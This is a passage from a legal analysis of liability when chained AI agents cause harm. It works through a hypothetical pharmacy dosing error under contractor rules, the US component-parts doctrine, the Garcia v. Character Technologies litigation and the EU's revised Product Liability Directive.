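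Sometimes an orchestrator creates its own AI sub-agents and writes their instructions, and no outside business takes on the job. In that case, whoever runs the orchestrator has not contracted anything out and cannot use the contractor rule, but may have a claim against the model's supplier.

If an orchestrator tells an outside agent which formula to apply, which patient records to ignore and how to round, the orchestrator has retained control over those parts of the method, and the firm running the orchestrator should answer for those instructions. An orchestrator that sends a corrected body weight and asks for a new dose has changed the task, as any customer might, but has not retained control over how the agent does it.

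The dosing agent in the pharmacy case is opaque, so the orchestrator could reword its request ten times and still have no control over how the agent calculates a dose. The old premise that a firm does not control how its contractor works therefore holds here. The second reason for the rule also applies, because the provider presumably knows more about dosing than the pharmacy's software does.

It is harder to say whether control that the orchestrator could have used, but didn't, is enough to set aside the contractor rule. *Sandoval* leaves room for the view that outsiders need to show only that the hirer kept the authority. But being able to type an instruction does not by itself give the orchestrator authority over the work, since the provider may have set its agent to disregard such instructions. If that ability were enough, the contractor rule would cover almost no sub-agent that reads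 free text. Courts would do better to look at what the orchestrator dictated and what the provider's terms allowed it to dictate. Checking results should not count against the hirer on either approach, so a pharmacy can demand units and reject odd doses without becoming responsible for the method.

### Injuries to the contractor's own workers

California treats a contractor's injured workers differently from other victims. Under a line of cases that began with *Privette v. Superior Court* in 1993, a hirer is presumed to hand the contractor all responsibility for the safety of the contractor's workers, including those of lower-tier subcontractors. These workers generally can't sue the hirer, even for choosing the contractor carelessly. Advocate (2022) describes *Privette* as an exception to the peculiar-risk doctrine, which otherwise makes hirers liable for harm caused by dangerous work. Workers'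 compensation already pays these workers and protects their employer from lawsuits, so a hirer who could be sued could end up paying more than the contractor who caused the accident.

In *Sandoval*, Qualcomm hired an engineering firm to inspect electrical equipment, cut the power to the circuit due for inspection, and told the firm which other circuits were still live. The firm's president then had the cover removed from a live circuit. Martin Sandoval, a specialist the firm had brought in, touched it with a metal tape measure and suffered third-degree burns over a third of his body. A jury awarded him more than $7 million and put 46% of the fault on Qualcomm. The state's highest court ordered judgment for Qualcomm, which had disclosed the danger and handed over the site. A contractor's worker can still win against the hirer if the hirer hid a danger that the contractor couldn't reasonably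 discover, or if the hirer actually used its retained control in a way that contributed to the injury.

The pharmacy can't use this protection against its patient, who is an outsider with no workers' compensation to cover the injury. The court says that judges have generally preferred to leave the loss with the firm that wanted the work done rather than with an outsider. *Privette* would matter if a chain of AI agents hurt, for example, a driver employed by the pharmacy's delivery contractor.

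### Dangerous work

A hirer who chose a contractor carefully may also be liable for harm the contractor negligently causes if the work carries a peculiar risk, meaning a special danger that calls for special precautions. In *Pusey v. Bator* (2002), a steel-drum manufacturer had hired a security company after thefts from its parking lot, and one of the guards shot and killed Derrell Pusey. According to *When can a business be held liable for an independent contractor's negligence?*, the plant's superintendent knew that the guards often carried guns. The Ohio Supreme Court held that the manufacturer would be liable if a jury found the security company negligent.

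Dispensing medicine is similar in some ways, since tenfold errors are a known danger and a pharmacist's check is a precaution against them. But a court could equally regard a repeat prescription as routine work that ordinary care makes safe. The exception also requires a careless contractor, and the dosing provider gave the right number. The exception would be more useful against a pharmacy whose seller ran the orchestrator, if the seller carelessly let it act on numbers without units.

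### Does the pharmacy's duty survive delegation?

Some duties stay with the hirer even when someone else does the work. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), the California Supreme Court considered the case of a driver whose brakes failed three months after she had them overhauled. Only a mechanic could have seen the faulty work. The court refused to make her strictly liable, but held that her duty to maintain the brakes was non-delegable, so she was liable for the mechanic's negligence. In a companion case, *Clark v. Dziabas*, the court tied that duty to the safety rules in the state's Vehicle Code.

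The same reasoning could apply to the pharmacy if its state's rules require a pharmacist to review each prescription. A pharmacy that left the review to software run by another firm would then answer for that firm's carelessness, even if it had chosen the firm carefully. Without such a rule, the patient would have to persuade a court that the relationship between pharmacy and patient is enough to create the duty.

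English courts look at the defendant's relationship with the victim. In the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old suffered a serious brain injury in a school swimming lesson provided by a contractor. The court allowed her to argue that the council owed her a non-delegable duty. Lord Sumption listed five features that such cases share, leaving aside those about highways and hazardous work. The victim is especially vulnerable or dependent. A prior relationship puts the victim in the defendant's custody or care. The victim has no say in how the defendant performs its duty. The defendant has delegated a function that is integral to that duty, and the contractor is careless in performing that function. The duty depends on the defendant's control over the victim, and the defendant need not control the contractor.

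A hospital pharmacy that doses an inpatient would fit this description well. A high-street pharmacy filling a repeat order is a harder case, because its customers go home and are hardly in its custody, even though they can't see how it arrives at the dose. Lord Sumption approved an earlier decision that a hospital was not liable for an independent laboratory's work on a sample from someone it was not treating. A customer who pays the pharmacy directly may not need *Woodland*, because a firm that contracts to do careful work normally promises that whoever it uses will take care. In each case the pharmacy is liable only if somebody was careless in the delegated task, and again the weak point is more likely to be the orchestrator's reading of the number than the dosing agent's calculation.

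### Several tiers

On a building site, the owner hires a main contractor, which hires a scaffolding firm, which hires a small crew to put the scaffold up. If a crew member leaves a pole unfastened and it falls on a passer-by, the crew's employer is vicariously liable. The contractor rule protects each firm above it by default, but the passer-by can look for an exception at any level. The pharmacy's chain would have the same structure if the seller ran the orchestrator and the dosing agent called a further agent for drug data.

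| Building site | Pharmacy chain | What could make this firm pay for the mistake at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Pharmacy | A non-delegable duty, such as keeping the pavement safe; work with a peculiar risk |
| Main contractor | Orchestrator's seller | Dictating how the firms below do their work |
| Scaffolding firm | Dosing provider | Hiring a crew without checking that it was competent |
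| Crew's employer | Drug-data provider | Its own or its worker's carelessness |

Firms that pay can often recover from the firm below, and many have an indemnity clause for the purpose.

Liability for careless selection does not extend far up a chain of contractors. The trial judge in *Alonzo* held that Menholt Farms' responsibility ended with its choice of Braaten Farms, and that Braaten's choice of driver was "one step too far removed". One appeal judge disagreed, reasoning that a jury could find that a haulage firm that doesn't check its drivers is itself a careless contractor. The appeal judge's view suits AI agents better. A farmer may find it awkward to ask a neighbour about hiring, but an orchestrator can ask every candidate whether it passes work on and how it vets the agents it uses, and reject those that don't answer.

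A firm that owes a non-delegable duty also answers for careless work by subcontractors further down the chain. In *Woodland* the council had contracted with one woman's business, which supplied the swimming teacher, and the court thought the extra step made no difference. If the pharmacy owes its patient such a duty, it answers for careless work by the drug-data provider, even though it has never heard of that firm.

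## When does the maker of one part answer for the whole system?

The rules on contracted-out work apply to firms that hand work to others. Firms that supply parts can also be liable under product liability law, but the component-parts doctrine protects them if their parts are not defective. If the dosing agent is a part without defects, its provider is not liable to the patient under product liability law.

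### The rule

US courts usually take the doctrine from section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, another of the American Law Institute's summaries. It covers firms in the business of selling or distributing product components. Such a firm is liable for harm to people or property from the finished product in either of these situations:

- The component is defective in itself, and that defect causes the harm.
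- The firm "substantially participates" in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and the product's defect causes the harm.

In the participation case, the component can be flawless. The supplier pays because it helped to design something dangerous.

Official comment e to section 5 gives examples of substantial participation. The assembler may invite the supplier to design a component specifically for the assembler's product, or to help change the product so that the component fits. The supplier may also play a large role in deciding which component best suits the product. Building a component to the buyer's specifications, or providing technical service or advice about it, is not enough.

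In *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), the Tennessee Supreme Court adopted the section and the comment. McArthur Davis worked on an automated press line at Sharp's microwave-oven plant in Memphis. Komatsu had made the presses, and another company, Orii, had drawn the layout to Sharp's specifications. Each press had a "light curtain", an infrared beam that stopped the line if anything broke it. But the layout put a robot inside the beam of the last press, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. In 1996 Davis reached in to remove scrap metal, a colleague restarted the line from the main control panel, and the press crushed his hand.

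Davis's own expert criticised the line but had no complaint about the press as a stand-alone machine. A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu, and the appeal court asked the Tennessee Supreme Court whether the doctrine was part of state law. The justices held that it was, noting that every court faced with the question had adopted it, and left Komatsu's liability to the federal courts. A Komatsu technician had installed the presses, but under comment e that service would not by itself make Komatsu responsible for the layout.

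### What counts as taking part

A bad signal between two machines caused the accident in *Toshiba International Corporation v. Shannon Henry and Teresa Henry*, which the Texas Court of Appeals decided in 2004. Toshiba made an inverter, a device that sets a motor's speed, and Alcoa wired it into a machine for winding scrap aluminium. Alcoa's control panel set the speed with a single switch, closed for slow and open for fast, so if the switch failed to close, the inverter received the signal for fast. The winder had started too fast ten to twelve times before. When it happened again, Shannon Henry jumped back, caught his trousers on a hydraulic line and fell. A jury awarded him and his wife $430,610 against Toshiba.

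The inverter had responded correctly to the signal it received. The Henrys argued that Toshiba had nonetheless taken part in the integration, because it supplied a 46-page manual and a helpline number. The appeal court disagreed and held that Toshiba owed them no duty, because the manual was generic, the inverter could also run a fan or a rock crusher, and Alcoa alone had designed the panel. On that reasoning, a provider does not take part in designing an orchestrator by publishing documentation and a list of its agent's skills.

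Courts have distinguished among other suppliers by how involved they were in designing the whole system. The account of the motor case below comes from the law firm Hodgson Russ, and the other cases come from the Texas and Tennessee opinions.

| Part | What the supplier did | Responsible for the whole? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat in a garbage truck | Sold a seat that the truck's maker chose and fitted into its own design | No |
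| Brake, gearbox and control box for a tram | Sold the parts with a wiring diagram, and had no say in the rest of the tram | No |
| Lumber for a set of bleachers | Did not know the use and did not recommend the grade | No |
| Motor for a heat-recovery ventilator | Consulted repeatedly with the ventilator's maker, joined in the design and recommended the motor | The court refused to let it off |

### Why suppliers of many-purpose parts escape

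The main reason not to hold every supplier liable for the whole product is that each would have to study products it had no part in developing, while the assembler already has to understand the whole. The Tennessee Supreme Court quotes judges who feared that suppliers would have to hire machine-design experts, or an expert in every customer's line of business. Buyers of parts would then pay for the same review many times over.

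The argument is strongest for parts with many different uses. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* (2025), a model jury instruction, cites a court that gave chains, valves, sand and gravel as examples. Sellers of such parts cannot become experts in every product that might contain them.

California's version of the doctrine comes from two California Supreme Court decisions in 2016. In *Webb v. Special Electric*, the court described a protection for component suppliers with the same two exceptions as section 5. Although courts call the protection a defence, the victim has to prove that an exception applies. In *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties*, the court limited the protection to components that change when a manufacturer builds them into a different product. A supplier cannot rely on the protection if the component itself injures someone while being used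 as the supplier intended.

*Ramos* could help the patient's lawyers because the dosing agent stayed on its provider's servers, unchanged, and did exactly what the provider offered it to do. If the protection did not apply, the provider could no longer argue that the assembler was responsible for warning about the combination. The patient would still have to prove a defect, but a missing warning can count as one.

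The doctrine can leave victims without compensation when the assembler cannot pay. According to the law firm Thompson Coe's *Component Suppliers*, courts have declined to hold suppliers of non-defective parts liable even when the maker of the final product was insolvent, as in the lawsuits over jaw implants that contained DuPont material.

### Warning about other people's parts

A manufacturer may sometimes have to warn about parts it did not supply. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) discusses *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which a manufacturer had sold turbines without insulation and asbestos parts from other firms were added later. Workers who had inhaled the asbestos sued the turbine maker for failing to warn them. The US Supreme Court allowed such claims, reasoning that the maker of the product is often better placed than the parts maker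 to warn about the combination.

The ruling applies to maritime law and has three conditions. The product must require the added part, the manufacturer must have reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and the manufacturer must have no reason to believe that users will realise the danger. An orchestrator that cannot do its job without outside agents resembles the turbine. If its seller knew that such agents sometimes return numbers without units, and a pharmacy would not expect that, the seller should have warned the pharmacy. The case for a duty on the dosing provider is weaker, since its agent can work out a dose without any particular orchestrator.

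Sharkey would go further than the Court did. In Sharkey's example, a developer who learns that users are retraining its image generator to make abusive images of children may have a duty to warn or build in safeguards. But an image generator does not require such images the way a turbine requires insulation, so a court would have to extend *DeVries* to cover the developer.

### A part that meets its specification

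The dosing agent did what its specification required, but that protects its provider only against a claim that the agent was badly made. A claim that the design was defective challenges the specification itself. According to Sharkey, most US courts decide such claims by weighing the design's risks against its benefits, and a minority require the victim to show a reasonable alternative. An obvious alternative here is to return the number and its unit in separate fields.

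A bare "5" is dangerous only when something else misreads it. The Texas court in *Toshiba* concluded that a supplier need not build in a safety feature that matters only for one buyer's use. For instance, a spa's intake needs a cover to keep out bathers' hair, but the pump maker does not have to supply it.

This gives a workable test. A missing safeguard is a fault in the part if nearly every buyer would be safer with it, and a fault in the combination if only this buyer needed it. Anyone who acts on a dose needs to know the unit, so by this test the dosing agent is itself defective.

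Toshiba's manual showed how to wire the panel so that a failed switch would stop the machine, and that counted in Toshiba's favour. The provider can fairly claim much the same position if the dosing agent's documentation said that all doses are in milligrams, or if the agent would have given the unit on request. But Toshiba wrote for engineers who had time to read the manual before they built anything, while the provider offered its agent to software that would choose it and act on its answer within seconds. The patient's argument is stronger if the provider had reason to know that callers often ignored the documentation, and a court would want evidence of that.

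Some combinations fail without any such flaw. Suppose one agent writes dates with the day first and another reads them with the month first, and both conventions are common and documented. Neither design endangers callers in general. Under section 5, a victim would have to seek compensation from whoever combined the two agents, or from a supplier that helped design the combined system.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

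The best-known attempt to use the doctrine against an AI company ended in a settlement. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots that play invented characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

Google had not made or distributed the app. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's founders had developed an earlier chatbot model, LaMDA, at Google, and that they left to start their own company after Google refused to release it for safety reasons. She also alleged that the model behind Character.AI was first built at Google, and that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. Google also supplied the computing power, through a cloud partnership that began in 2023. In August 2024 it paid $2.7 billion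 for a licence to the company's model and rehired the founders.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed the claim against Google as a component maker to go ahead. Google had argued that the app contained none of its own technology and that Google had no part in any integration. The claim required Google to have supplied a component, which it would not have done if Character Technologies had merely used techniques that Google had made public. But Garcia had alleged that Google contributed technology to this particular app, and at that stage the court had to take the allegations as true.

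The court then found enough to suggest substantial participation, because Garcia had alleged that the app could not have existed without Google's computing infrastructure. It contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company designed car seats with the carmaker but did not take a substantial part in fitting them into the car. Finally, Garcia had alleged that the model's humanlike manner made the app defective and led Setzer to read too much into its words.

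The finding on participation is the weakest part of the ruling. Renting out computing power looks much like the technical services that, under comment e, do not count as participation by themselves, and the court did not discuss the comment. The court had better evidence that Google participated, because Google had tailored its services to the company's needs, but it mentioned this only when it allowed a separate claim that Google had knowingly assisted the wrong.

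The law professor Eric Goldman feared a much wider effect. Goldman wrote in the blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the ruling seems to expose any firm that lets others build on its model to strict liability for whatever they build, and expected such firms to respond by keeping their models to themselves. This reading goes further than the order, since Garcia had alleged a long and unusually close relationship and the court said that making technology public is not supplying a component. But the court did not say how much less involvement would still be enough.

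The ruling decided only that the allegations, if true, would support a claim. It did not establish that Google supplied any part of the model, that the app was defective, or that a defect caused the death. Other courts need not follow it, and Goldman thought the result could change once Google could present evidence.

In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle a lawsuit linked to a teenager's suicide, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the lawsuit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). They also agreed to settle related cases in Colorado, New York and Texas, and the court documents did not disclose the terms, the Associated Press (2026) reported. So there is no final judgment on whether a model developer can be liable as a component supplier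 for someone else's chatbot.

Character.AI entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026 and began looking for a buyer, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). The doctrine does not make a supplier liable merely because the assembler has run out of money, so a family with a new claim of this kind might have to prove Google's participation to recover damages.

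### Models, tools and the dosing agent

A general-purpose model is the closest thing in AI to sand or gravel. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), its developer cannot foresee many of its final uses, and courts do not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan by phone. It will therefore be hard to prove that a developer participated in designing the whole system if it offers the same model to everyone on the same terms.

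The developer can still be liable for a defect in the model itself. Some faults, such as a tendency to reproduce private training data, would appear in almost any application built on the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that developers can prevent this more reliably than the many firms that build on their models. The patient could similarly argue that the model behind the orchestrator was defective because it filled in a missing unit without signalling any doubt. To win that argument, the patient would need to show that a safer model was feasible. But a rule in the orchestrator against numbers without units would be much simpler, so a court would probably hold the orchestrator's seller responsible.

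The developer's position changes if it adapts a model for one customer. If it trains the model on the seller's dispensing records and tests it inside the orchestrator, the seller has invited it to design a component for a particular product, which is comment e's first example. If the seller instead does the training itself with the developer's standard tools, the developer is closer to Toshiba with its manual.

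*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* points out that the doctrine is also hard to apply to adapted models, because section 5 assumes one can still tell the part from the whole. Further training changes the model throughout, and no one can easily divide the result into the developer's part and the customer's. Courts would have to examine each modification and its link to the harm, which would make cases slower and more expensive. This is less of a problem between two agents that only exchange messages, because each remains a separate system.

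Railway's deletion service, like the inverter, carried out a valid command. But Jer Crane complained about the missing confirmation step and the storage of backups alongside the data. Both are risky for every customer, so they are arguably defects in the tool itself. Railway later made deletions reversible, which suggests that a safer design was feasible, although US evidence rules generally bar a claimant from using a later fix to prove a defect. Strict product liability covers injury and damage to property, but much of what the rental businesses lost that weekend was time and income.

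The dosing agent's provider took no part in designing the orchestrator, gave every caller the same kind of answer, and may never have heard of the pharmacy. Unless it did more, such as helping the orchestrator's seller write the selection rules, the patient's claim against it depends on whether a number without a unit is itself a defect.

### Who assembles a part chosen at run time?

Section 5 assumes that somebody designs the finished product and has a chance to examine the parts. The court opinions describe a product that another firm designed, assembled, installed and sold. In the pharmacy, nobody did that. The orchestrator found the dosing agent while an order was waiting, and the combination may have lasted only seconds. Without an assembler, every supplier can say it did not do the integration, so the doctrine protects all of them and the patient has nobody to sue.

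When an orchestrator selects the parts, the assembler is whoever designed the selection process, because the orchestrator can combine only the parts that its rules allow. The firm that wrote the rules decided whether a candidate had to declare its units, pass a test or appear on an approved list. Although the firm didn't choose this dosing agent, it decided what would count as an acceptable one, just as a lamp maker decides which bulbs will fit without seeing any of them. If the firm left the choice to the model's judgment, that was also a design decision.

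This reply is convincing, and the wording of comment e supports it. If the pharmacy is the assembler because it put the whole system into use, then the orchestrator is a component, and its seller played a large role in deciding which other components best served the system. That is one of the comment's examples of substantial participation. So the seller cannot avoid liability by arguing that the pharmacy was the real assembler. It also doesn't matter that the pharmacy never sold the system, since Sharp and Alcoa had built their machinery for their own use.

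The reply is harder to apply when several firms shaped the selection. The pharmacy switched off the pharmacist's check, and it may also have loosened default rules that the seller supplied. A marketplace may have ranked the candidates. The seller can't foresee every setting a customer might choose, but it can foresee the settings it offers. If one of them lets the orchestrator act on a number without a unit, the seller built in that possibility.

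Run-time selection also weakens the reason for sparing suppliers from liability. Toshiba could not know whether a given inverter would drive a fan or a scrap winder, but the dosing provider's system receives each request, which may show that the medicine is a liquid and that another agent will act on the answer. The supplier can then learn about the use with almost no effort.

That does not let a supplier see the whole chain. A firm can generally see and control only the components it manages, according to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider* (2026). *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that users know best what they are using the AI for but may not know about failures that firms further up the chain have found. It would make sense to hold the dosing provider responsible for what the request reveals and for known weaknesses it does not disclose, but not for how the orchestrator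 interprets a clear answer.

### Botero Arcila's factors

Beatriz Botero Arcila, a law professor at Sciences Po in Paris, uses the cases on components and raw materials as a source of principles for AI. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) proposes that courts consider several factors:

- the relative expertise of the firms involved
- the point in the AI life cycle at which safety measures are most efficient
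- the context in which the system is used
- whether component suppliers should foresee specific uses and risks
- how far each firm took part in the outcome that caused the harm

In the pharmacy case, the dosing provider knows the most about doses, and the orchestrator's seller knows the most about how its software handles numbers. A safeguard would have been most efficient at the handoff, where either firm could have added one. Medicine calls for great care. The dosing provider should foresee that someone will give a patient the dose it calculates, and it could foresee a confusion of units more easily than either model developer could. The seller and the pharmacy were the most involved in what happened. Together, these factors suggest liability mainly for the seller and the pharmacy, some for the dosing provider, and little or none for the model developers.

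This is a more sensible result than one that depends entirely on whether the dosing agent is "defective in itself". It is also less predictable, because the factors have no assigned weights and may give little help to a firm deciding in advance whether it needs insurance or a stricter design. The article also describes the life cycle as programming, fine-tuning and implementation, but an orchestrator keeps choosing parts after all three.

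Botero Arcila also wrote a report for Mozilla. As Mozilla (2025) summarises it, the report proposes that firms along the chain share responsibility where the victim can show fault, and that the law ease the burden of proof and give victims better access to evidence. It also recommends that courts and regulators apply product liability or another strict rule in some cases.

### Is software a product?

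Section 5 applies only to components of products, and US courts disagree about whether software is a product. The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property that a firm distributes commercially. Other things can qualify if they are distributed and used in much the same way as tangible property. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and information as products. In a case Sharkey describes, mushroom foragers became severely ill after relying on an encyclopaedia, and the court rejected their product liability claim because the book's contents were thought and expression. But some courts have treated aeronautical charts as products, partly because publishers mass-produce them without tailoring them to the reader.

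The same division appears in cases about apps. A California state court held that Facebook, as a platform that connects people, is more like a service. A federal court in the same state let product claims proceed against social media companies over particular platform features. In Florida, a trial court found that Lyft's app was a product because the claim concerned the app's design, which allegedly distracted a driver who then hit a pedestrian. The Florida federal court in *Garcia* likewise treated Character.AI as a product so far as the claims concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, and not the ideas or expressions in it.

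Goldman rejects this distinction, arguing that an app's design is part of what its developer expresses and that one cannot describe a defect in a chatbot without describing what the chatbot says. Goldman would hold that intangible things are never products. Sharkey, by contrast, would drop the tangibility test and ask whether a firm mass-produces something that could cause widespread harm. On that approach, ChatGPT is a product, while an agent tuned on one law firm's work looks more like a service.

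Sharkey's distinction has an awkward effect on section 5. The more closely a developer adapts a model to one customer's system, the more likely it is to have substantially participated in that system's design. But adaptation also makes the model look like a service, and section 5 does not apply to services. A court should notice that the same facts support both arguments. It would be odd to excuse a developer from strict liability because of the work that tied its model to the dangerous product.

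The dosing provider would argue that it supplied only information, the number 5, which was correct. The patient has the better argument, because the complaint is about the form of the answer, which is a design choice. The answer also went to software that acted on it, with no reader to think it over first, which makes it more like a chart than a mushroom guide. The provider also offered the same agent to every caller, even though each dose was for an individual patient.

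If a court decided that the agent was a service, the patient would have to prove that the provider was careless. That would not change the test much, because reasonable care and sound design both require a unit. The provider would also keep some protection as a supplier. The Henrys sued Toshiba for negligence as well as product liability, and the Texas court held that Toshiba owed them no duty. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective software and components, as *Law at the Speed of AI* notes, so a patient there would not have to prove that software is a product.

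## What do the statutes already passed say about the chain?

US courts still disagree about whether software is a product, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems. The directive holds manufacturers strictly liable for defects and has rules for products that several firms built together. The other statutes do less for an injured person. The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on firms along the chain but gives victims no right to damages, and a California law removes one defence but doesn't determine which defendant is liable.

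### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that a firm first supplies or puts into service in the EU after 8 December 2026. The new directive originally applied only to products supplied after 9 December, and the 1985 directive covers only those supplied before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) fixed this by moving the new directive's date one day earlier.

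An AI agent launched before then stays under the old rules, which do not mention software. But the recitals (introductory explanatory paragraphs) of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treat a substantially modified product as a new one. An update or the effect of an AI system's continuous learning can be a substantial modification, so an agent launched in 2025 could come under the new rules in 2027.

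Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve other states, including Germany, had drafts. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament scheduled its final vote for 8 October, according to Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and passed the bill that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reported that the new German rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. Austria will almost certainly be late, since its government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's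 *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

A state's delay in implementing the Directive matters to victims because a directive binds states, and a patient generally cannot rely on it directly against a private firm. Until the state acts, its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

### Software, services and parts

The Directive covers software whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the recitals treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It doesn't cover free and open-source software that nobody developed or supplied commercially. If a firm builds such software into a commercial product, the firm is liable for defects in the software, rather than the volunteers who wrote it.

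Information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the contents of an e-book. But the dosing provider's argument that it supplied only information should fail here for the same reason as in the US.

A component is anything, tangible or not, that is part of a product or connected to it. The Directive does not cover services on their own, but it counts a "related service" as a component. A related service is a digital service, such as the supply of traffic data to a navigation system, that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A dosing agent fits the definition well if the orchestrator cannot fill an order for a liquid medicine without one.

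The manufacturer of the whole product is liable for a component only if the component was added under the "manufacturer's control". This condition is met if the manufacturer connects the component, or authorises or consents to someone else connecting it. But under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending brands or failing to prohibit a part. The orchestrator's seller will argue that supporting an open standard such as A2A merely makes a connection technically possible.

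The recital fits the maker of a smart-home hub, whose customers can connect any lamp they like. The orchestrator is different because it found the dosing agent and made the connection itself. The definition covers a manufacturer that "performs" the interconnection, which seems to include a seller whose software makes the connection, if the seller wrote the selection rules. No court has ruled on this yet. The seller has a stronger case if the pharmacy wrote the rules.

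Advertising can also bring an outside service within the seller's control. The recitals give the example of a television advertised as including a video app that buyers have to download from another firm's website. The television maker is liable for the app's defects together with the app's maker. A seller that promotes its orchestrator as able to get doses from outside agents is in much the same position.

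### Who is liable

The manufacturer of a defective product is liable for the harm it causes, including harm from a defective component within the manufacturer's control. The component's maker is also liable if the component made the whole product defective. If the component was outside the manufacturer's control, the victim can still claim from the component's maker, provided the component is itself a product, as software is.

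A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. Product safety rules may define what is substantial. Where they don't, the modification must both change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and create a new hazard or alter or increase an existing one. A firm that retrains a general-purpose model to fill prescriptions could meet both conditions. The pharmacy probably did not meet them when it switched off the pharmacist's check. If the check was a setting in the orchestrator, the seller presumably foresaw that customers might turn it off. If it was the pharmacy's own routine, it was never part of the product.

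The pharmacy is therefore not liable under the Directive. It would be if it had built the orchestrator for its own use, since the definition of a manufacturer includes firms that do this. Because it did not, the patient has to sue it under national negligence law, which the Directive leaves in place.

When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. This works for physical goods, but an orchestrator may connect to a dosing agent that runs on a foreign server and whose provider has no importer or representative in the EU. An online platform can be liable if it fails to identify a responsible firm within a month of a request, but only if consumers make contracts with traders on it. This excludes a directory that a pharmacy's software searches. The orchestrator's seller may then be the only defendant the victim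 can easily sue.

If several firms are liable, the victim can collect the whole loss from any of them, and the firm that pays can seek recourse from the others under national law. A manufacturer that builds another firm's software into its product can waive this recourse by contract if the other firm was a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market. This rule is meant to support innovation, and the victim loses nothing because the manufacturer still owes the full amount. When an orchestrator selects software at run time, though, the two firms may have no contract containing such a waiver unless the orchestrator accepts the small firm's standard terms.

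Neither a contract nor national law can limit what an injured person may claim under the Directive, so a limit like the one in Cursor's standard terms would have no effect on such a claim.

### Evidence and losses

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. To make this easier, the Directive lets the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made the claim plausible, as far as disclosure is necessary and proportionate. The court can require the defendant to compile new documents, and it can protect trade secrets.

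The court must also presume some facts unless the defendant disproves them:

- It presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.
- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect.
- It presumes either or both if proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, for instance because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

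A claimant can show that proof is excessively difficult without explaining how the AI system works. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have drafted less demanding versions of the excessive-difficulty condition, which may conflict with the Directive because it mostly bars states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules.

Only natural persons can recover, and only for death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Property used only for work is excluded, and so is any data used for work, even if it also has private uses. Financial loss alone is not enough.

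PocketOS would get nothing under these rules because it is a company and the lost data was business data. The same is true of the rental businesses. Their customers lost time and perhaps money but were not injured. Much of the harm AI agents do in ordinary commerce is of this kind, so the Directive matters most in fields such as medicine and transport.

### The pharmacy case in the EU

Suppose both agents came onto the EU market after 8 December 2026, in a state that has transposed the Directive. The patient claims the $1,000,000 from the orchestrator's seller and from the dosing provider.

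A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider how other products, including connected ones, could foreseeably affect it. This greatly helps the patient against the seller, because an orchestrator is meant to work with other agents, and some of them will return a number without a unit. The patient could also argue that a tenfold overdose on a routine order is an obvious malfunction, so the court should presume that the orchestrator, which wrote the wrong instruction, was defective. The seller could try to rebut that presumption. Most states also allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, but the seller could not use it here because confusion between units is an old and well-known hazard.

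The claim against the dosing provider depends on foreseeable use, which includes callers acting on the answer without looking anything up. Instructions count in assessing whether a product is defective, but under the recitals a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. So documentation stating that every dose is in milligrams would probably help the provider less than Toshiba's manual helped Toshiba in Texas.

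If the patient sues the provider as the maker of a component, the provider can also escape liability by proving that the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design or to instructions from its manufacturer. Under the US component-parts doctrine, the victim bears the burden of proof instead. The provider's defence would clearly work if the orchestrator had asked for a bare number. On the actual facts, the provider would argue that the fault lay in the orchestrator's design, which allowed it to accept a bare number.

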